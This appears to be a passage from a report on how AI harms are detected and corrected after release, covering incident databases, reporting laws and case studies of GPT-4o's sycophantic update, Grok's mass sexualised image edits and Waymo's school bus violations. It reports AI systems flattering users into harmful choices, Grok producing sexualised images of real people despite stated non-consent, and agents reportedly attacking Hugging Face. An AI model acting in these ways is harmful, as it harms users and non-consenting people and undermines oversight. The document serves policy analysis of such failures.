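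Pinning brings back patch lag even when the provider controls every copy of a model. Suppose the provider in the earlier example corrects its newest version after four days and 400 harms. If a tenth of all use stays pinned to the old version for another 180 days, that use would cause 10 harms a day, or 1,800 in total, which is most of the harm. Providers rarely publish how much of their traffic goes to old versions, so outsiders cannot easily work out the completion rate of an announced fix.

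Unlike a carmaker, the provider can address this without the customer's help, by putting a filter in front of every version, including old ones, or by retiring the faulty version early. A filter may catch only part of the problem, and early retirement could break products that people depend on. O'Brien and colleagues worried that this risk would make providers reluctant to act. A provider could reduce the difficulty by stating in its contracts that serious safety fixes will apply to pinned versions too, so that customers prepare for them.

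Downloaded copies of open-weight models are most like the forgotten servers in the long tail.

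## AI incident records: what follows a reported harm

Nobody counts corrections to AI models the way NHTSA counts repaired cars. The closest substitute is a handful of public databases that collect reports of AI harms, mostly from the news. They give a fair idea of what companies, courts and regulators say they did after a harm became public, but contain very little about whether a fix reached every copy of the model or kept working.

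### Three databases built from the news

McGregor, who began building the AI Incident Database in 2018, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes with AI because nobody kept a shared record of them. Each entry must describe an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, and an AI system must be involved. Anyone can submit a news report through a web form, and editors decide whether to add it. By March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). A handful of people, mostly current or former editors, had each submitted hundreds of reports.

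The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also takes submissions from the public. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger AI Incidents Monitor, which automatically searches the world's news.

A harm enters these databases only after a journalist has heard of it, connected it with AI and found it worth writing about. By then, someone has already taken the first two steps of a correction by noticing the harm and tracing it. Harms that nobody traces are missing, so the databases cannot show how common such harms are. Hoffmann (2025) adds in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that some harms, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships, never occur as a single event. The AI Incident Database also relies almost entirely on reports in English.

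News reports rarely explain why a system failed. Richards and colleagues describe an exception, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Official investigators published detailed findings, and a researcher used those and other reports to identify 24 separate sources of risk. Most incidents get no such investigation. The number of articles about an incident is also a poor guide to its importance. One prolific submitter reported stopping the search for articles when new ones added nothing or when time ran out.

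### Harms that a better model would not fix

A correction also has to change the right thing, which often isn't the model. Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied more than 200 incidents and found six ways AI leads to harm. The last column of the table below is an interpretation of what a correction would involve.

| How the harm arises | Example | What somebody would have to change |
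|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | An app made to produce fake nude pictures of real people | Whether anyone may offer the app |
| Misuse | Forum users produce hate speech in cloned celebrity voices | Filters, or who gets access |
| Attack on the system | Users word requests so as to get around a chatbot's safeguards | Filters or training |
| AI failure | Facial recognition software identifies the wrong suspect | The software |
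| Failed human oversight | Reviewers accept the results of software that flagged 97% of English tests as suspicious | How reviewers check the results |
| Integration harm | Scheduling software works as intended but gives shop staff unpredictable hours | How the employer uses the software |

In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann found that AI failures contributed to 89. Fix-after-incident safety suits these cases best, because a developer can in principle repair the system. In another 48, outsiders could not tell whether the developer had meant the system to do harm or a user had misused it, so it was unclear who should make the correction. The sample reflects what makes the news, so it probably understates how common integration harm is, since such harm is less spectacular than a deepfake (a fake but realistic image, video or voice recording).

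The English tests show that a harm can be easy to see and still go uncorrected. The testing organisation used voice recognition to catch people sitting the test for others. Two members of staff had to agree before it invalidated a result, yet they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas. Any one flagged test could have involved cheating, but flagging 97% of tests should have made someone suspect the software.

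### Few official responses

Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have tried to tag reports that contain a response from the system's developer or its deployer (the organisation that puts it to use). Richards and colleagues found tags on 163 reports, covering 48 of the 962 incidents. Even these figures overstate how often organisations responded. The database defines a response as a public official statement from an organisation allegedly responsible, and 97% of the tagged reports did not meet that definition. Many described what victims, parents or lawmakers had done. In others, a spokesperson blamed somebody else. For example, the maker of a tool for predicting sepsis pointed out that hospitals could adjust it themselves.

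Only five reports were official responses. They included a Microsoft blog post about its chatbot Tay and a report from a company whose security robot had hit a toddler. The companies said they would learn from the incidents, but none explained what it had learnt or would do differently.

Incidents were no more likely to get a response when the organisation behind the system was known. A single known organisation had both developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents where nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system made up 9% of the total but 29% of those with a response. The response rate was therefore roughly 4% for the first group and 15% for the second.

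This is because other people responded instead. Most of the anonymous incidents involved deepfakes. When fake nude pictures of pupils circulated at a high school in New Jersey, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and members of Congress reintroduced a bill, which gave that incident 21 tagged responses. Timing may also exaggerate the difference. Editors began tagging only in 2023, and most deepfake incidents are recent, so their reports were more likely to go through the new procedure.

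Legal pressure seemed to help. In seven incidents with a tagged response, a company had harmed users of a system it both developed and deployed. Authorities held the company to account in three of those, partly under existing trading and data laws. In most of the other four, the company did little more than make a statement or temporarily switch off a feature. Richards and colleagues also suspect that companies take harm to organisations more seriously than harm to users, but their main evidence is one comparison. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay abused its users, but when Microsoft had harmed an organisation, it opened an investigation within a month.

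Researchers found no responses from large technology companies in cases where another business had deployed their language models. Many people use AI through such businesses, so this gap could matter more than the small number of cases suggests.

### Many announced responses

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, appear to have found the opposite. They collected 9,705 entries from the three databases and one news article for each. A language model then listed every post-incident action described in each article and sorted the actions into 32 types.

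| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,200 | 1,478 | 7,027 |
| No response extracted | 64 (5%) | 260 (18%) | 2,479 (35%) |
| *Share of the classified entries that mention:* | | | |
| An investigation | 43% | 33% | 30% |
| Reporting or disclosure of the incident | 42% | 30% | 29% |
| Action by a court or the police | 22% | 22% | 24% |

Popchanovska and colleagues found that 95% of entries in the AI Incident Database mention some response, while Richards and colleagues found a tagged response for only 5% of incidents. The results are compatible because the studies count different things. Popchanovska and colleagues include apologies, lawsuits and police inquiries, regardless of who initiated them. Some response usually follows a harm that reaches the news, but the company responsible seldom gives an official account.

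The 2,803 entries without a response can't all be counted as ignored harms, because the researchers told the model to give the same answer when an article described no AI incident. This probably explains much of the difference between the share of entries without a response in a database that editors check (5%) and in one that a program compiles from the news (35%).

Between 19.5% and 25.2% of classified entries, depending on the database, mention a restriction on the system, such as withdrawing it, disabling a feature or pausing its use in one country. This is the most relevant figure for fix-after-incident safety. Legal or regulatory action was more common, at 33.5% to 44.6%. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that companies seldom publish engineering fixes, whereas lawsuits and fines make the news, so the true share of corrections could be higher. However, their category of restrictions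 is broad enough to include OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT would remind users to take breaks.

The study's strongest caution is that it records what people announced, and does not establish that anyone carried it out or that it worked. For example, after readers found errors in its AI-written articles, the news site CNET told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write them. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

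The study also cannot measure how long remedies took, because it used only one article per entry. For the AI Incident Database, the researchers took the first report linked to each incident, which may have appeared long before the company did anything. A fix announced a month later would not count.

#### Whether the same failure comes back

Neither response study measures whether incidents recur, and Popchanovska and colleagues leave that question to future work. Similar incidents do accumulate. Richards and colleagues counted 41 Tesla crashes, and Hoffmann counted at least 11 wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition. Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition only after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

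These counts do not show that fixes failed. Entries rarely include which version of a system was running or whether anyone had corrected it. A second crash could involve a corrected car, an uncorrected one or a different fault. Measuring recurrence would require the date of each fix and the version involved in each later incident. Companies have that information, but news reports almost never include it.

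### What the law now requires companies to report

By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted rules requiring reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026). New York followed in December. The European and American rules differ mainly in what triggers a report.

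| Rule | Who must report | Main triggers | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
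| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Much the same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | Code voluntary; the duties behind it enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Catastrophic harm; theft of weights or loss of control that injures or kills someone; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
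| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that made this postponement, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

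That delay did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, which became enforceable on 2 August, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents without undue delay, whether or not they signed the code. The Omnibus also put the EU's AI Office in sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A single regulator should therefore see reports about both the model and the product for a chatbot like ChatGPT.

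OpenAI had filed a serious incident report by September 2026, and commentators were soon arguing about whether the law required one. Hennis (2026) doubted it in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, but Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that companies had to report the July break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, though they might not have to report future incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the affair as the first test of enforcement. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the European Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Outsiders will find it harder to track incidents reported under California's law, because the state exempts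 the reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries.

The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or finds that its model was probably involved. They can bring in a regulator sooner, but they do little to speed up detection, since a company that takes a year to connect a harm with its model can still meet every deadline in the table.

### Reporting systems that could shorten detection

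To detect harms sooner, a reporting system has to collect information before anyone is sure of the cause. An earlier, longer version of Wei and Heim's paper (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws lessons from nine American industries, including aviation, medicine and nuclear power.

Some of those lessons are about who can report. In a European poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A person harmed by an insurance company's chatbot will therefore probably complain to the insurer, and the developer of the underlying model may never hear about it. Wei and Heim suggest that both developers and the businesses that use their models should take reports from users. Some developers have no channel for reporting harm, and existing forms do not always include a question about what harm occurred. China already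 requires providers to offer such a channel, and SB 53 adds a public channel run by the state.

Reporting near misses could make a larger difference because they far outnumber harmful incidents. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Suppose a fault in a chatbot injures one user a month and nearly injures 50 others, and users report 6% of these events, as in the median study of drug reactions. If the provider needs three reports to see a pattern, it would wait 50 months if users reported only injuries, but about a month if they also reported near misses. The real gain would be smaller because people are less likely to report events that didn't harm them. Near-miss reporting would also do little for users whose delusions a chatbot encourages.

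Companies can use vague definitions to avoid reporting. Several American states did not require companies to report stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies used that exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. After states closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. The dispute over OpenAI's report suggests that the EU's definition has a similar weakness. Wei and Heim also favour reporting in stages, with a short notice soon after discovery and the details later, so that companies can warn others before they finish investigating.

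Fear of punishment also discourages people from reporting incidents. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. Airline staff trust NASA's confidential reporting system partly because NASA does not regulate airlines. But that model does not transfer easily. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar system. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and already share little about their models.

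An incident reporting system designed for learning conflicts with one designed to hold companies responsible, so Wei and Heim suggest running them separately. Mandatory reporting can still reduce harm. In one study they cite, identity theft complaints fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to the state's attorney general.

### Lawsuits

A lawsuit can complete the second step of a correction, tracing the harm to its cause, when complaints have not. Arkansas began using an algorithm to set home-care hours for people with disabilities. Many lost hours although their needs had not changed, and they complained. Hoffmann recounts that neither the state agency nor the software company found anything wrong until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the algorithm. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and had miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the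 people in the programme.

In other cases a court penalises somebody who cannot change the model. Popchanovska and colleagues traced five records of lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that AI had invented. Courts fined the lawyers or made them pay costs, and the records contain no mention of restrictions on the AI. Air Canada had more control over its chatbot, which had invented a refund rule. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$812. A payment that small gives an airline little reason to fix its chatbot unless many passengers sue.

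The threat of lawsuits can also slow detection. In March 2026 an American jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits waiting. McGregor argues that verdicts like this discourage companies from writing down what their products did, because a frank account of a failure would help an opposing lawyer. McGregor advises company lawyers to turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That might get faults fixed sooner, but it could also deprive injured people of the evidence they need. McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, where sharing information is already normal. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the main kinds of incident and begin with voluntary reporting.

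In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in, arguing that the company's safeguards were inadequate and that it should have foreseen the attack (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A suit by a state avoids one of the weaknesses Shavell identified in liability, its dependence on scattered victims deciding to sue. The court has yet to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack and, if so, what it would have to pay or change. That could take years, and by then OpenAI may have replaced the models involved several times.

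## Case reports: three corrections where the developer controlled every copy

For a few well-known incidents, company statements, official filings and outsiders' tests provide information missing from the public databases, enough to follow the correction almost day by day. Three of these incidents involve ChatGPT, the chatbot Grok and Waymo's driverless taxis. Each developer could change every copy without waiting for anyone else, so conditions for fix-after-incident safety were about as favourable as possible.

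### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In spring 2025, ChatGPT ran mainly on a model called GPT-4o, and about 500 million people used the service each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI moved users to an updated version on 24 and 25 April. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers pleased people at the expense of being honest or useful. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

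OpenAI spent the next two days watching users' reactions and its internal measurements. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong, according to its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

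The detection delay was therefore about three days. The first fix came within hours, and the faulty version was gone about five days after its release began. These delays are close to those of the hypothetical hosted model in the theory section. OpenAI sensibly relied on its weak fix only for the day it needed to produce a complete one, whereas the FAA relied on a weak fix for months after the first 737 MAX crash.

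#### Why the tests missed it

In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers by combining several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

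Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests focused mostly on malicious use, and a trial of the new version with a small number of ordinary users. None of these measured sycophancy. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. If someone asks whether to leave a job to sell a hopeless invention, a model that praises the idea may get a thumbs-up that evening, while the person loses the money months later, after the trial has ended. The trial also measured success partly with the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just used in training, so it was unlikely to reveal a problem with them. Wentworth's software executive made a similar mistake with the count of error messages.

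OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk with each new model, and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test results and a successful trial, and decided to release the update. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The episode is thus weaker evidence for correcting models after release than the speed of the rollback suggests. OpenAI could have avoided the incident by taking its testers more seriously. Afterwards it promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics looked good.

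#### The complaints that the rollback did not settle

The rollback removed the April update, but it may not have removed sycophancy from GPT-4o. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 27 April that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, which implies the problem began before that week. OpenAI's staff had also been discussing the risk for some time.

Later lawsuits concern GPT-4o more generally. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that months of conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to their son's death. OpenAI denies responsibility. Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so the update cannot have played any part. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, several of them alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged suicide or delusions. Some of the events in these cases happened after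 the rollback, when users were back on the earlier version.

The April fault was easy to notice because ChatGPT changed overnight and millions of people could compare it with what they had used the week before. Users had no such comparison for a milder form of the same tendency that had been present for months. In the drug records, too, a sudden, unusual reaction was easier to notice than a small rise in a common illness.

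#### Withdrawn, restored and retired

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The company had removed it to simplify its product, not to correct a fault, but the reversal still shows how hard a withdrawal can be. O'Brien and colleagues worried about dependence among hospitals and power companies, but the partly emotional dependence of ChatGPT users was enough to bring GPT-4o back. The users most attached to GPT-4o's warmth were probably also among those most exposed to its flattery.

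OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. It said at the time that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that could be hundreds of thousands of people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), business and education customers could keep using it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and other companies' software could still reach it through the API. As with any pinned model, a fault in GPT-4o could therefore persist after the model was retired from ChatGPT.

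### Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's company, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users discovered they could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person or put them in a bikini. Grok's account then posted the altered picture publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, The New York Times).

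#### How many images

The best-known estimate is 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, which took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. An analysis assisted by AI classed 12,995 of these as sexualised, according to figures reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up, that gives

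$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.6\text{ million} \approx 3.0\text{ million}$$

With a sample this large, sampling error could shift the total by only about 30,000 images either way. The total depends far more on CCDH's definition, which included any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Consent was not part of the definition, so the 3 million images probably include some that harmed nobody.

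Conger and colleagues made a separate, deliberately cautious estimate for the same newspaper report. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked some of the results by hand, and concluded that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The newspaper's figure is therefore a useful check on CCDH's, and it supports a total in the millions.

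The number of images of children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the images as at least 23,000 items of child sexual abuse material. That overstates the finding, because 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and the count did not apply a legal test. Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. CCDH's category also includes children in underwear or swimwear, so its estimate could be right even if no child in the images was naked.

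#### Two restrictions

Grok's own account posted the evidence of this harm publicly, so no investigation was needed to find it. By 3 January the account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes, according to Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026). Because the account belongs to the chatbot, it is unclear whether any employee wrote or approved the message. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that another researcher, Genevieve Oh, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day that week.

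On the night of 8 to 9 January, X imposed its first restriction, limiting image creation through Grok's account to paying users. Six days had passed since the account's admission. If Grok kept to the average rate in CCDH's estimate, it produced about 1.6 million sexualised images in those six days, roughly half of CCDH's estimated total.

The restriction was also weak. It substantially cut the number of images by reducing how many people could make them, but it did not change what Grok would do for those who paid. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) pointed out that people who did not pay could still edit images and digitally undress people. X could have switched off image editing for everyone while it prepared a proper filter. Because the editing feature was new, this would have been equivalent to OpenAI's rollback.

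On 14 January X went further and said that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing for anybody. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rule did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

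#### The retests

Reuters tested Grok itself after the second restriction. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They often added that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carries the results:

| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
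|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. Grok made more pictures of one man even after a reporter wrote that the man had seen the earlier ones and was crying.

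The fall from 82% to 67% might reflect an improvement, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The reporters may also have worded their requests differently in the second round. They asked X and xAI whether anything had changed between the rounds, but neither answered the question, and xAI sent only a repeated message reading "Legacy Media Lies".

The reporters also tried the same or nearly the same requests on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused all of them. So an effective filter was technically possible, and xAI chose to correct too little. Honda's first Takata recall was also far too small, but xAI had much less excuse because the tests had shown where the harm continued.

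Moving the images out of public view reduced harm, because much of the injury to the women and children came from strangers seeing the pictures. Reuters confirmed that Grok's public account no longer produced them in such numbers. But the move also made the remaining harm harder to count, since outsiders cannot sample what people make in a private app the way CCDH could sample millions of public posts. A database that relies on news reports could therefore overstate the improvement.

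Regulators moved much more slowly. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. On 3 December, as an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect, Vergnolle asked whether Europe needed a new law or only had to enforce its existing rules.

### Waymo and the school buses

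In Texas and many other states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to stay stopped. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it had to file with NHTSA for its recall.

Waymo designs its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With that release, a car waiting for a stopped school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The fix made waiting for the bus take priority over staying out of its way.

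| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives the August software |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later attributes to the fault |
| October | NHTSA opens an investigation; Waymo's engineers find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix without waiting for its next scheduled release |
| 5–17 November | All 3,067 affected cars receive the fix |
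| 1 December | A Waymo passes a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two further incidents in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA begins to examine whether the fix was adequate |

Because Waymo owns the cars, it had updated all of them within eight weeks of the first known event, which is extremely quick for a car recall. The completion rate was already 100% on the day Waymo filed the recall, so it would count as a complete success in NHTSA's statistics, although a completion rate does not count failures that return.

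#### How well the fix worked

In late November, Austin's school district told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 times a week. In its letter (Austin ISD, 2025), the district called it alarming that five of these violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that an update was in place. But Waymo was still sending out the fix until 17 November, so some of the cars may not have had it yet, which makes these five violations weaker evidence that the fix failed.

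The violation on 1 December is more informative, because every car had the fix by then. According to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, students were boarding and the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for almost a minute when the Waymo went past. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the district had counted 24 violations by 20 January, though Education Week (2026) gives 23. That is four or five more in two months that included the Christmas holidays. The rate may have fallen by about half after the fix, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

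When NHTSA opened its new inquiry in November 2026, it said that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This is good evidence of recurrence, but it does not show that the fix was useless. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and NHTSA may have been counting for much longer afterwards. For example, if there were 1.5 violations a week for eight weeks and the fix then cut the rate by three-quarters, it would take about 32 more weeks of school for the violations after the fix to equal those before it. NHTSA keeps its total confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much the rate changed.

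#### The human in Michigan

The incident on 12 January shows one way a failure can return even if the original fix works. At about 7:55 a.m., a Waymo with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. It correctly stopped, then queried Waymo's remote assistance staff about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. These details come from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

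The software had correctly stopped the car, but a person then overruled it. Waymo had corrected one cause of the violations, but human error could still cause them, with the same danger to a child crossing the road. Waymo would have needed to correct both the software and its human oversight.

There may have been a third cause. Waymo told NHTSA that the fault appeared only with the August software. But Atlanta's schools counted nine violations "since May 2025", according to Education Week. If any of those came before the August release, something else must have caused them.

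#### Who noticed

Waymo says its own monitoring identified the event on 22 September. The district's evidence came from cameras on Austin's school buses, which record any vehicle that passes illegally and caught the failures that continued after the fix. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because it has the cameras. Reports from Atlanta depend on somebody happening to see the car.

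A low count in a city without cameras is therefore weak evidence that Waymo's cars behave well there. The best check on the fix also came from an organisation that had nothing to gain by declaring it a success. Few chatbot users have a comparable check. For example, a school that can film the road outside its bus cannot record what a chatbot tells its students at home.

#### Whether to keep driving

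The school district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children travel until it could show that its cars would obey the law. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked in an email whether Waymo had agreed (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request. When it announced the recall on 5 December, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

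Waymo defended itself by citing its overall safety record. In Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), it said that its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. It also told NHTSA that the school bus fault had caused no collisions, and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. If the comparison with human drivers is right, a long suspension could cause more injuries, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus illegally.

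But Waymo can't answer a complaint about one particular fault by citing a good average safety record. Koopman's rough calculation suggests that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses, though nobody has published a careful estimate. Koopman mentions less drastic precautions than a full suspension, such as putting human safety drivers in the cars or using school bus tracking apps to avoid the buses. The district had asked Waymo to suspend service for only a few hours on school days, so agreeing would probably have sacrificed little safety benefit.

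Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The wording suggests that Waymo received at least one citation in March or shortly before.

If true, the statement is fairly strong evidence of a real improvement. About 20 weeks of school fell between the end of March and early November, and at the rate of autumn 2025, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in that time. The district had earlier documented 19 violations, but NHTSA's summary lists only eight citations from Austin. At that ratio, 30 violations would probably have led to about a dozen citations. This assumes that Waymo's cars met school buses in Austin as often as before. NHTSA can demand Waymo's own records, so its inquiry should eventually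 settle the matter.

### What made the difference

OpenAI had the easiest fault to correct, because one update had caused it and the company still had the previous version. A rollback like this works only if the earlier version is acceptable. Waymo could in principle have gone back to its software from before August, but it would have lost its other improvements, and the Atlanta reports suggest the older software may have had the same problem. Waymo and xAI needed to produce new behaviour that would work in situations they had not anticipated.

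| Step | GPT-4o update | Grok's image editing | Waymo and school buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | Worked within about 3 days | Worked at once | Worked, with help from bus cameras |
| Tracing it | Worked at once | Worked at once | Worked for one cause within weeks |
| Making a fix | Worked within hours, then fully by rollback | Slow and partial | Worked for one cause |
| Reaching every copy | Worked in about a day | Failed, as the app and website stayed open | Worked in 12 days |
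| Holding | The update did not return, but broader complaints continued | Failed in Reuters' retests | Failed for at least two months; may have worked since March |

The fourth step means something slightly different for Grok. xAI had no old copies to track down, but people could reach the image model in several ways, and xAI corrected only one of them. A provider that announces a fix to "the chatbot" may likewise have left the same model unchanged in an app, a business product or the API.

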